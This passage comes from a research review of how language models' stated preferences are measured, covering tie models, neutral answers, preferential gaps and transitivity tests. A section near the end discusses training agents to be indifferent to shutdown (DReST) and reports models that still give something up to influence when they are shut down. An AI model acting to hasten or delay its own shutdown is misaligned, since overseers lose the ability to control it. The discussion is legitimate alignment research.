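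Between 48.2% and 100% of answers to the stated questions were neutral, depending on the model. Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "Depends". The models differed more clearly by family in the dilemmas. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 and LLaMA-4 usually picked an action, while versions of Mistral-3-8B gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma.

The stated ranking used each value's win rate. For the dilemmas, a chosen action counted as a win for the values that supported it and a loss for the values behind the other action, and Elo ratings, a system from chess based on Bradley–Terry, turned the results into a ranking. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between each model's two rankings:

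| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Markedly higher, such as 0.7 instead of 0.2 for LLaMA-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When only the stated questions allowed neutral answers, more capable models also had more closely matching rankings. The rank correlation was 0.58 among the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. There was no such link when both formats forced a choice or when both allowed neutral answers. With 16 models and several comparisons, this is suggestive at best, and the linear correlation of 0.42 was not statistically significant.

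The middle row is good evidence that forced answers to abstract questions contain a lot of noise. When a model could decline comparisons it had no settled answer to, its remaining answers better predicted its choices in the dilemmas. This doesn't show that the resulting ranking controls those choices. When the researchers put a model's own stated ranking into its system prompt and told it to follow that order, the ranking often matched its choices less well, and consistently so for the Claude models.

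All these rankings exclude neutral answers. Mahajan and colleagues left them out because such answers don't show which value comes first and would fill the rankings with ties. They acknowledge that this affects their results, and in their discussion they recommend modelling neutrality explicitly instead of discarding it.

A win rate among decisive answers therefore doesn't account for how highly the opposing values rank. Suppose privacy beats the three lowest-ranked values and every other comparison involving it is answered "Depends". Its win rate is three out of three, or 100%. Truthfulness beats 12 values, loses to two and has a neutral result against privacy, so its win rate is 12 out of 14, or 86%. Excluding neutral answers puts privacy first. Counting them as half-wins gives privacy 9 points out of 15 and truthfulness 12.5, which reverses the order. Neither ranking is obviously correct,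 but readers should know that the order depends on how neutral answers are treated.

Another is that some rankings rest on very few answers. Five wordings of each of 240 ordered pairs produce 1,200 answers per model. If 48% of those answers are neutral, each value appears in about 78 decisive comparisons. At 99%, the cutoff above which Mahajan and colleagues excluded models from the correlations, each value appears in an average of 1.5. A ranking of 16 values from so little data would be mostly chance, and a random ranking has an expected correlation of zero with any other ranking.

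The near-zero correlations in the last row of the table therefore do not show that the models' stated values conflict with their choices. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation an unreliable summary in this case. The neutrality rates are more reliable because they use every answer.

The concern about ties is also easier to address than the paper suggests. Rank correlations can handle ties by giving tied values their average rank. Karnysheva and colleagues use a distance between preference orderings that also counts the pairs that are tied in one ordering but not in the other. Either method would allow a model with many neutral answers to have a ranking with many ties, which describes its answers more accurately than a strict order from 1 to 16.

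### Whether ties become rarer as the gap grows

Unlike the other treatments, both tie models predict that ties are most common between options with equal scores and become steadily rarer as the gap grows. With a tie parameter of 2.5, Davidson's model predicts 56% ties at a gap of zero, 35% at a gap of 3 and 17% at a gap of 5. If the no-preference rate in real data stays flat as the gap grows, or varies with something else, ties don't measure closeness in value and the model will distort the scores.

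To test this, researchers can group pairs by the difference between their fitted scores and check whether the no-preference rate falls as the difference grows. They should fit the scores to other answers, such as forced choices or comparisons with other options. If the fit includes the ties being tested, the result is partly circular, because a tie model gives two options closer scores when they often tie.

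Most of the evidence comes from people voting on chatbots' replies, and it is mixed. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 106,000 Chatbot Arena votes and found that draws were about equally common whatever the difference between the two chatbots' ratings. They were slightly rarer only in the top tenth of differences, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate. The user's question mattered more. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones, where both chatbots could be expected to give the same correct reply.

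Across this and two similar data sets, ignoring draws when updating the ratings made predictions more accurate, by an average of 0.5% to 3% in relative terms for the four rating systems. Removing the same number of votes at random had no such effect. The gain is small, but if draws were good evidence of equal quality, we would expect ignoring them to make predictions less accurate.

Lee, by contrast, reports that ties in Chatbot Arena are concentrated among pairs of chatbots with narrow margins. Lee measures closeness by the share of decisive votes each chatbot won in that pairing, whereas Tang and colleagues use the difference between overall ratings. Two chatbots with different overall ratings could still be evenly matched on the questions users put to that pair, which would weaken the link between ties and rating differences. Both results are also compatible with closeness having a modest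 effect on ties that the type of question often outweighs.

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted both tie models to about 1.4 million votes on 129 chatbots, a fifth of them ties. With a single tie parameter, neither model reproduced the ties well. They then let the tie parameter vary between pairs, calculating it from several numbers for each chatbot. With ten numbers per chatbot, the typical error in the Rao–Kupper model's predicted count of ties fell from 67 to 32 per pair on votes held out from the fitting. With 20, the error rose to 66 because the model had begun to fit noise. Some chatbots evidently tie more often than their scores can explain. The rankings changed little between models, especially near the top, so the choice of tie model affects the distances between chatbots' scores more than their order.

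None of this is direct evidence about a language model's own preferences, but some studies have used language models as judges. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), the judges compared passages that people had already graded for relevance to a query. Tie rates ranged from about 24% to over 45% and, as the tie models predict, rose as the two passages' grades got closer. However, in about three-quarters of the tied pairs, the judge had contradicted itself rather than expressed no preference. It had chosen a different passage in each presentation order, with more than 95% confidence both times.

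Contradictory answers will fit a tie model even if the system never expresses indifference. In the position-bias model, the log-odds of choosing the kayak are d + b when it is listed first and d − b when it is listed second. Suppose researchers ask once in each order, count an option as the winner if it is chosen both times, and record a tie if the answers conflict. The odds of a kayak win against a horse win are then e^(2d), and the probability of a tie is (e^b + e^−b) times the square root of the product of the two win probabilities. This is exactly Davidson's model, with a gap of 2d and a tie parameter of e^b + e^−b. With b at 2 and d at 0.5, 77% of results would be ties, and that share would fall as the gap grew.

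In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) combine the two kinds of tie. Their language models judge one another's replies against a written set of values and may declare a tie. The researchers also record a tie when a judge contradicts itself after the order of the replies is reversed. They fit Davidson's model with a separate tie parameter for each judge, which is sensible given how much judges differ. But each parameter then combines a judge's willingness to declare a tie with its position bias and its inconsistency. Position bias alone cannot explain their results, because it would produce a tie parameter of e^b + e^−b, which is never less than 2, and one set of judges had parameters between 1.15 and 1.62. Researchers who want to test whether no-preference answers are more common when options are close in value should count contradictions separately.

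Explicit ties can also be too rare to model. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs of responses and could answer "A", "B" or "TIE". It almost always chose a side, although scoring responses separately from 0 to 100 had produced a tie rate of 66.5%. Its choices were right 66.3% of the time when the true difference in quality was small and 94.1% when it was large, so close pairs led to more errors instead of ties. Researchers therefore can't carry a tie parameter over from one system or question format to another.

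Published work has largely not applied this test to preferences. Mahajan and colleagues report neutrality for each model, not for each pair of values. In the country questions, GPT-4o's no-preference rate was 100% for every pair, including pairs that the forced scale had separated. The rate did not vary with the size of the difference, but a threshold larger than all the differences between countries would produce the same result. Repeating the questions with larger differences, such as one life against a thousand, would show whether the rate falls.

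If the rate of no-preference answers does not depend on the gap between two options' scores, researchers can give every pair its own tie parameter in Davidson's model. The scores are then the same as if they had dropped those answers, and the tie parameters only reflect how often each pair produced one.

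## What an answer of no preference can mean

A tie model estimates how often a system answers "no preference", but not why it does so. The same answer can come from at least six sources. Each has a sign that researchers can look for by changing the question:

| Source | Example | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value | Two kayaks that differ only in colour | Any improvement to either one decides the choice |
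| Preferential gap | A kayak and a horse | An improvement that decides between two kayaks doesn't decide between the kayak and the horse |
| Conflict | Saving your mother or 1,000 strangers | Removing the main consideration on one side decides the choice, but raising the stakes equally on both sides doesn't |
| Missing information | Two drugs for an undescribed patient | A fact about the patient decides the choice, and the opposite fact reverses it |
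| Trained neutrality or refusal | Lives in two countries | The answer survives large improvements but changes when the same trade-off has a different topic |
| Failure to process the question | Two long contracts | The answer changes when the question is shorter or the model has room to reason |

These sources overlap because a preferential gap is a pattern in choices that conflict, missing information or training may cause. For example, someone torn between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers would probably still be torn if there were 1,001 strangers.

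Missing information is fairly easy to test for. If a model has no preference between two drugs, researchers can add in one conversation that the patient is allergic to the first drug, and in another that the patient is allergic to the second. They should also test an irrelevant fact, such as the patient's name, to check that the model isn't just responding to a longer prompt. The "Depends" answer in Mahajan and colleagues' study combined missing information with conflict.

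A model trained to be neutral can still have a preference. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, distinguishes conditional from unconditional preferences with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog prefers to eat it unless its owner objects. A language model could likewise favour one option except where its training or prompt calls for neutrality. To test this, researchers can replace two real countries in a question with two invented towns and keep everything else the same. They can also check whether an earlier checkpoint names an option where the current model doesn't.

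Researchers can catch a failure to process the question by including a few comparisons with an obvious answer, such as a kayak versus the same kayak plus $1,000. A model that reports no preference there either failed to process the options or gives that answer to every question.

### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers use small improvements to argue that two options can fail to be equally good even when neither is better. Joseph Raz made the argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and Ruth Chang later developed it. In one of Chang's examples, you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup, but not better than the coffee. The coffee and the first tea are therefore not equally good, because if they were, the more fragrant tea would also be better than the coffee.

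Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Both views fit the same record of choices, so researchers who study choices don't need to settle the dispute.

A more serious objection for measurement is that you might not know which drink you like more. Someone unsure which of two drugs works better would probably stay unsure if one became a penny cheaper, even if the drugs were equally good. The argument therefore shows that the person doesn't confidently judge the options equal, which is weaker than showing that the options aren't equal.

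Thornley defines a preferential gap using the same test, stated in terms of choice. He calls anything the agent prefers to an option a *sweetening* of it and anything the agent likes less a *souring*, and either can be used to detect a gap.

*Invulnerable incomplete preferences* gives a version of the test for agents that can accept several options at once. If one acceptable option improves and the set of acceptable options stays the same, there is a preferential gap. Gerasimou (2021) used a question format that would suit this version in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, letting 138 people choose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most people's choices came close to maximising a single utility function with at least one tie, and typically more than three. Preferential gaps don't fit a single scale, so this is some evidence that these people valued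 different goods equally. Researchers could give a language model the same kind of menu, then improve one of the items it accepted and check whether the set it accepts changes.

### A series of sweetened options

Suppose a system reports no preference between a kayak and a horse. Researchers first check that it chooses the kayak with a sum of money over the same kayak without it, since otherwise the money doesn't make the kayak more attractive to the system. They then ask for a forced choice between the kayak with the money and the horse, and repeat this with larger sums.

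The table shows how often three hypothetical systems would choose the kayak with the money over the horse. The first two value the plain kayak and the horse equally, but the second follows the Bradley–Terry model, with each $1,000 adding 1 to the log-odds of choosing the kayak. The third has a preferential gap and chooses at random until the money exceeds $1,500.

| Sum added to the kayak | Equal value, no noise | Equal value, with noise | Preferential gap |
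|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $100 | 100% | 52% | 50% |
| $500 | 100% | 62% | 50% |
| $1,000 | 100% | 73% | 50% |
| $2,000 | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| $4,000 | 100% | 98% | 100% |

A set of utility functions, instead of a single one, can represent the third system. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes this approach as the dominant tradition for incomplete preferences. One function might value the horse at $1,500 more than the kayak, and another might do the reverse. The system prefers an option only when every function ranks it higher, so it would prefer the kayak only if more than $1,500 were added to it.

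Noise makes the second system look like the third. At $100, researchers would need about 3,100 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 52% and 50%. At $1,000, they would need about 35. They should therefore collect most of their answers in the middle of the series, where the two systems differ most.

The check with two kayaks doesn't remove this problem. Noise in the value of kayaks affects both kayaks equally. A noisy system might therefore take the extra $100 every time when choosing between kayaks, but take the kayak with $100 over the horse only 52% of the time. This looks like the tea and coffee case, even though here the system values the plain kayak and the horse equally. The whole series is better evidence than any single step. With noise, the share starts rising with the first dollar, while with a gap it stays flat and then rises. Researchers who can read the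 logits can look for this early rise without collecting thousands of answers.

*Insensitivity to small sums* can also produce a flat stretch. A system might ignore $100 when choosing between a kayak and a horse, much as a house buyer ignores the last few hundred dollars of a price, yet notice it when the options are otherwise equal. This still counts as a preferential gap under Thornley's definition, which depends only on choices, but it doesn't show that the system finds kayaks and horses hard to compare. Running the same series on two similar horses would help test this explanation. If $500 decides between the horses but not between a horse and a kayak, insensitivity to small sums is a poor explanation.

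Researchers can also ask what sum would make the two options equal. Psychologists call this *matching*, and in people it can give different results from choice. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an experiment with two programmes for cleaning up a polluted beach. Of 104 people who chose between them, 48% took the programme that did better on pollution. Another 170 people did the matching task, and their answers favoured that programme in only 12% of cases. We would expect this mismatch if people have preferential gaps, because they could name any sum within the gap. It could also mean that each procedure draws on a different but complete set of preferences, so a mismatch is evidence of a gap but not proof.

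### Low stakes and conflict

The small-improvement test can show that two options are not equal in value, but it doesn't explain why the system can't choose. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model two reasons why people can't. In their model, a person has several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting family. Each priority can provide evidence for one of the two options, weighted by its importance. Let s⁺ be the total evidence for the first option and s⁻ the total for the second. The model uses their sum and their difference:

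r = s⁺ + s⁻ and κ = s⁺ − s⁻

There are two thresholds, τ_r for the stakes and τ_κ for conflict:

- If r is below τ_r, too little is at stake for a preference.
- If r reaches τ_r but the size of κ is below τ_κ × r, the person is in conflict.
- Otherwise the person prefers the option with more evidence.

Flanigan and Si's examples are a trolley that must hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and a choice between saving your mother and saving 1,000 strangers. The table uses made-up amounts of evidence for these examples and sets both thresholds to 0.25, which Flanigan and Si use in some of their simulations. With these thresholds, an improvement must be at least 0.25 to decide a choice between otherwise equal options.

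| First option or second option | s⁺ | s⁻ | r | κ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich or plastic bag | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Low stakes |
| The same, with the first option improved by 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.27 | First option |
| Strangers or mother | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.05 | Conflict |
| The same, with the first option improved by 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Conflict |

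Improving one option settles the trivial choice but not the hard one, so conflict produces a preferential gap. Flanigan and Si call the low-stakes state indifference, but it differs from valuing two options equally, because a tiny improvement can leave the total below the threshold and so fail to create a preference.

Raising the stakes on both sides also distinguishes the two states. With a threshold of 0.25, conflict ends only if one side has at least five-thirds as much evidence as the other, and multiplying both sides by the same number doesn't change that ratio. But multiplying the evidence about the sandwich and the bag by five gives 0.20 and 0.10, which is enough for a preference.

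A forced choice hides this distinction. Flanigan and Si prove that models such as Bradley–Terry are the special case in which both thresholds are zero and each priority's assessment of one case doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Only the difference κ then affects the answer. At the noise level in their simulations, the sandwich would get 55% of forced answers against the bag, and the mother would get 62% against the strangers. A reader couldn't tell from these percentages that the first choice is trivial and the second is terrible.

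Forced choices can also hide a priority completely. Suppose someone dividing two goods between a relative and another person mostly wants each to get one, but slightly favours the relative. If a researcher asks about one good at a time, the wish for equality gives them no reason to choose either person, because it depends on who gets the other good. The forced answers reveal only the slight favouritism, and a rule fitted to them would give the relative both goods. A no-preference answer here would reflect missing information, which the researcher could supply by saying who gets the other good.

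Flanigan and Si simulated people with random weights on five features of candidates for some benefit. When undecided, these people flipped a coin, followed their top priority or chose the candidate most like themselves. A Bradley–Terry learner then estimated the weights from the forced answers. The errors were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on the estimates lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the available value on average, but the worst single decision lost 17% to 39%.

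Letting the simulated people report indecision usually made learning much faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale that runs to 2. It was 0.16 with forced choices, even when those fitted the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and 0.34 when the learner dropped the undecided answers. Asking people to distinguish conflict from low stakes made almost no further difference to the speed of learning. However, the simulations assume that people report indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse the answer to avoid the effort of deciding.

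### Applying the model to a language model

Flanigan and Si's model describes people. Some of their evidence comes from interviews about who should receive a kidney, in which 18 of 20 participants showed signs of indecision at least once. They consider their results relevant to language models because developers train these models on people's comparisons, which is a separate matter from how a model makes its own choices.

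The model applies to a language model's choices only if the answers depend on several considerations with fairly stable weights and the no-preference answers follow the balance between them. Researchers could test this with dilemmas that set a number of lives against a promise, varying the number and the seriousness of the promise separately. No-preference answers should be most common when the two sides are about equally strong, stay common as both sides grow together, and become rare when either consideration disappears. A language model that has learned to stay neutral on moral questions would fail this test, because its answers would not change with the number of lives or the seriousness of the promise. Flanigan and Si's worry about overuse is also more serious for language models, since training can directly reward a noncommittal answer.

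Asking about each consideration separately would help in interpreting an answer of no preference. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, do this for the principles that people and AI systems use to judge replies. In their example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate, and the possible principles are accuracy, referring the user to an expert and reducing anxiety. If the principles favour different replies, they conflict, and if none favours either reply, they give no basis for a choice. Buyl and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed significantly from people in how they used their discretion. Researchers should therefore estimate how much weight a language model gives each consideration from its own answers, instead of using the weights people give.

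### What random choice shows

A 50–50 split in forced choices does not by itself show indifference. The system may value the options equally, have a preferential gap, or always pick the same letter, whichever option it labels. It may also favour the kayak under one wording and the horse under another.

Splits close to 50–50 are ambiguous too. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) points out that someone who is almost indifferent may choose differently on different occasions. On that view, the preferred option is the one they choose more than half the time, so choosing an option 52% of the time shows a slight preference for it. By Thornley's strict standard, any random choice shows a lack of preference. He infers a preferential gap rather than indifference only if the agent keeps choosing at random after one of the options has improved.

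The difference between indifference and a preferential gap matters for Thornley's proposal to design agents that don't care when people shut them down. Suppose an agent prefers a long run in which it earns $2 to a long run in which it earns $1. If its preferences are complete, it can be indifferent between a given short run and at most one of these long runs. It will have a preference between the short run and the other long run, which may give it a reason to hasten or delay its shutdown. Thornley therefore wants agents to have a preferential gap between any two runs of different lengths.

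*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reward called DReST to train agents to choose randomly between runs of different lengths. The agent faces the same situation several times, and developers erase its memory after each attempt. They multiply its reward for each attempt by λⁿ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and n is the number of times it has already chosen a run of that length. Suppose there are ten attempts and two possible lengths, λ is 0.9, and each attempt earns 1 before the discount. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹, or about 6.5. An agent that chooses each length with probability 1/2 earns about 8.0 on average. Strict alternation would earn about 8.2, but the agent can't alternate because it doesn't remember its last choice.

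An agent that chooses randomly under this reward can still be sensitive to improvements. If one length earned twice as much before the discount, the best policy would choose it 87% of the time, unless developers rescaled the rewards so that both lengths could earn the same. Thornley would still count choosing it 87% of the time as a lack of preference, although by a graded standard the agent would clearly prefer that length.

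Thornley also expects that an agent without a preference will not pay to change the odds. He describes an agent that fetches coffee and chooses at random between two identical cups. If it bribed the barista to raise its chance of getting the left cup from 50% to 90%, it would waste its owner's money. Refusing to pay is therefore further evidence of a lack of preference, but it doesn't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference, because an agent that values the two cups equally would also refuse.

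Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained language models with DReST, then tested them in situations where they could give something up to influence when shutdown occurs. According to their summary of the same title, the average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less for both models. This is encouraging evidence that DReST's training in random choice carries over to kinds of sacrifice that were not part of training. But an agent with no preference about when shutdown occurs would never give anything up to influence it, and 0.30 and 0.23 are far from zero. Some of the remaining probability could be noise, which researchers could estimate by measuring how often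 the models give something up when doing so has no effect on shutdown.

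## Testing whether one ranking lies behind the answers

A preference scale assumes that one set of scores underlies all of a system's answers. Checking whether the scores predict the winner of each pair is only a loose test of this assumption. A stricter test is to compare the win rates within groups of three options.

### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Suppose a system chooses a kayak over a horse, and the horse over a cloud storage account, at least half the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines three standards for how often it should then choose the kayak over the storage account:

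- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires a share of at least 50%.
- *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires a share above the smaller of the other two, unless all three are equal.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires a share at least as large as the larger of the other two.

The table applies these standards to invented shares. The last column shows whether a system could produce them by picking one of several fixed rankings at random before each answer.

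| Kayak over horse | Horse over storage | Kayak over storage | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 70% | 75% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 80% | 70% | 60% | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | Yes | No | No | No |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | No | No | No | Yes |

The Bradley–Terry model and the equal-noise Thurstone model always meet the strong standard, because the score gaps between options add up and a larger gap means the higher-scored option is chosen more often.

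The mixture column comes from counting rankings. In the fourth row, the horse ranks above the kayak in 1% of draws, and the storage account ranks above the horse in 1%. The kayak must therefore rank above the storage account in at least 98% of draws, so a share of 90% is impossible. In the first three rows the minimum is only 50%.

Only the last row contains a cycle, so counting cycles tests only the weak standard. Mazeika and colleagues found a cycle rate below 1% for the largest models, but those models could still violate the strong standard.

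The difference matters because researchers rarely ask about every pair. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that strong transitivity alone is enough to estimate win rates across a long list, but the weaker standards do not allow meaningful estimates.

### Seven language models and four lists

Chawla and colleagues tested the strong standard on seven open-weight (downloadable) models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Besides the questions about jokes, cities and a runaway car, they asked which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each question covered a list of 50 items, which gives 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

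The researchers first ranked the items by Borda count, which is each item's average win rate against all the others. In each group of three, they then measured how far the top item's share against the bottom item fell below the larger of the other two shares (top against middle and middle against bottom). In the third row of the table, this shortfall is 20 percentage points. A group without a shortfall counts as zero, and the final measure is the average over all groups.

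Some shortfalls occur by chance even with a single scale, because each share comes from a limited number of answers. To estimate their size, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts a share from the gap between two items' average win rates and never falls as the gap grows. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

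The curve uses average win rates in place of scores. The paper's appendix justifies this only for scores that are close together. Suppose most items score about 0 and the best two score 3 and 5. The best two have average win rates of about 95% and 99%, only four points apart, although the better one would beat the other 88% of the time. An item with a score of 0.16 also has an average win rate four points above that of an item at 0, but would beat it only 54% of the time. The curve has to predict the same share of wins for both pairs. Running the test on simulated Bradley–Terry answers with widely spread scores would show whether this causes false alarms.

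### Position and label habits in the test

Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of their four wordings and two orders, to rule out wording and order as causes. The excess shortfall remained in every combination they list. Its median across the eight ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

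However, fixing the order keeps position bias in the data. Suppose the kayak scores 4, the horse 2 and the storage account 0, and the option shown first gains 3 in log-odds. If researchers always show the storage account before the horse and the horse before the kayak, they get these results:

| Comparison | Log-odds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Storage account over horse | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 | 73% |
| Horse over kayak | 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 | 73% |
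| Storage account over kayak | 0 − 4 + 3 = −1 | 27% |

The system has a single scale, yet its answers form a cycle. If researchers pool the answers from both presentation orders, and the order bias is the same for every pair, the share of answers favouring an option depends only on the gap between the two scores, and the strong standard holds again. The pooled results are therefore better evidence against a single scale than the fixed-order results.

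The effect of labels is harder to rule out. In the paper's algorithm, each pair gets two random letters, which stay the same for all the wordings and both orders. If a model tends to pick certain letters, each pair is biased differently, and swapping the order does not remove the bias. A letter bias of 1 in log-odds could lower the kayak's share against the storage account from 90% to 77%, below the 80% that the strong standard requires. Chawla and colleagues note in the appendix that researchers could repeat the test with fixed labels, but they concentrated on wording and order.

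### Unequal noise

Random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Chawla and colleagues include this condition in their definition, so they write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. But Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstone model in which each outcome has its own variance, so that result does not cover their model.

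Suppose the kayak, the horse and the storage account have means of 1, 0 and −0.1 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. Thurstone's formula gives:

| Comparison | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kayak over horse | Φ(1 / 0.71) | 92% |
| Horse over storage account | Φ(0.1 / 5.02) | 51% |
| Kayak over storage account | Φ(1.1 / 5.02) | 59% |

The strong standard would require at least 92% in the last row. Judgements of the storage account are noisy, so every comparison with it is close to even, while the kayak still reliably beats the horse.

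These shares do meet the moderate standard, as they must in any Thurstone model. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) places such models in a wider family, where the share depends on the score gap divided by a kind of distance between the options. Here the distance is the standard deviation of the difference in noise. For the kayak and the storage account, the score gap equals the sum of the other two gaps, and the distance is at most the sum of the other two distances. Their ratio is therefore at least 1.1 / (0.71 + 5.02), or 0.19. This is above the smaller of the other two ratios, 1.41 and 0.02, so the kayak's share against the storage account can't fall below the smaller of the other two shares.

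The appendix to Chawla and colleagues' paper shows that their test excludes only models in which a single curve converts score differences into win rates for every pair. The test does not exclude models with unequal variances, because these require different curves for different pairs.

This weakens the paper's objection to *Utility Engineering*. The results are evidence that a Bradley–Terry or equal-noise Thurstone scale would misdescribe these seven models, but the scale that Mazeika and colleagues fitted might still describe them well. A well-established cycle would be better evidence against it, because in any Thurstone model the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time. The athlete, the executive and the old woman appear to form such a cycle. The table of results by wording and order gives no figures for weak or moderate transitivity, so it is hard to tell how common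 these cycles are.

### A mixture of rankings

Several consistent rankings can produce a cycle when researchers pool the answers. Suppose a system uses each of these rankings for a third of its answers:

- kayak, horse, storage account
- horse, storage account, kayak
- storage account, kayak, horse

The kayak beats the horse in two of the three rankings, the horse beats the storage account in two, and the storage account beats the kayak in two. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785. Chawla and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in language models, which learn from text written by millions of people with incompatible values.

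In their model, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Σ πₖ { αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) e^sₖ(x) / [e^sₖ(x) + e^sₖ(y)] }

where the sum runs over the components, each with its own set of scores sₖ. For each answer, the system draws component k with probability πₖ. It then flips a coin with probability αₖ and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers added the coin flip because language models often refuse to choose in hard cases and may say that they are picking at random. This term can't break the strong standard by itself. With one component and α at 0.2, it squeezes every share into the range from 10% to 90% but leaves the shares in the same order.

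The researchers allowed up to five components and summarised their weights as an effective count, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the weight of component k. The count is 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. For people's answers to the moral dilemmas, the weights were 59%, 26% and 15%, giving an effective count of about 2.6. Answers in the largest component tended to protect children and pregnant women, while those in the next largest protected law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors.

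On the same dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had an effective count of 1.00 and DeepSeek-R1 14B had 4.89. The paper gives a convergence warning when the fitting algorithm may not have settled on a reliable answer. Neither of these results has a warning, but four of the 29 fits do: DeepSeek-R1 14B and OLMo 3 7B on jokes, Qwen 2.5 14B on the moral dilemmas, and Qwen 3.6 35B on half-lives.

DeepSeek's count is uncertain because it is close to the limit of five. In simulations with one, two, three or five true components, the method recovered the scores least accurately when there were five. The count is better evidence that one component fits poorly than that DeepSeek has five separate moral outlooks.

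Gemma's count of 1.00 also doesn't guarantee that a single scale fits its answers. Its median excess shortfall on the dilemmas was 3.3 percentage points when the researchers fixed the wording and order. OLMo 3 7B also had a count of 1.00 on half-lives, with an excess shortfall of 7.7 points. Position bias could explain the mismatch, since it remains in the fixed-order data but partly cancels in the pooled answers that the researchers used to count components.

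The best evidence for the mixture comes from predicting held-out answers. Chawla and colleagues left out all the answers on a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the missing shares. In most cases the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry scale with or without coin flips, and the gains were largest on half-lives and moral dilemmas. Random letter habits couldn't help predict answers on new pairs, so some of the structure must come from the options themselves.

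The comparison left out one obvious alternative, a Thurstone scale with unequal variances. The omission matters for DeepSeek's answers about cities, where Denver ranked third in two components with a combined weight of 41% but 41st in the dominant one. Groups that included Denver violated the strong standard more than twice as often as average. A single scale that gave Denver an unusually large variance would also predict that Denver wins some comparisons against much bigger cities and loses others to much smaller ones. It would need only two numbers per city instead of the five that a five-component model needs.

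### A test on seven moral principles

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested mixtures of rankings more directly. They asked five models which of two acts is morally worse, such as swerving to run over a squirrel or sponsoring a bake sale for a rival team. Each act violated one of seven principles, including physical care, fairness and loyalty. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all run without reasoning.

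There were six sets of acts, from more to less severe, and each had 21 pairs. The researchers presented every pair in both orders but analysed the orders separately, which gave 60 sets of answers across the five models. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly, so the shares contain no sampling noise. They then applied three tests:

| Test | Requirement | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
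| Weak | Every share follows one ranking at least 50% of the time | 36 of 60 |
| High certainty | Every share follows one ranking at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture | Some mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduces every share | 13 of 60 |

If a model had picked every winner by coin flip, only about one set in 400 would have passed the weak test, so the answers clearly had some structure. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets passing.

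The mixture result is a problem for Chawla and colleagues' explanation, because their model is itself a mixture of rankings. Each Bradley–Terry component and each coin flip amounts to drawing a ranking at random, so adding components couldn't make the model fit the 47 sets that failed.

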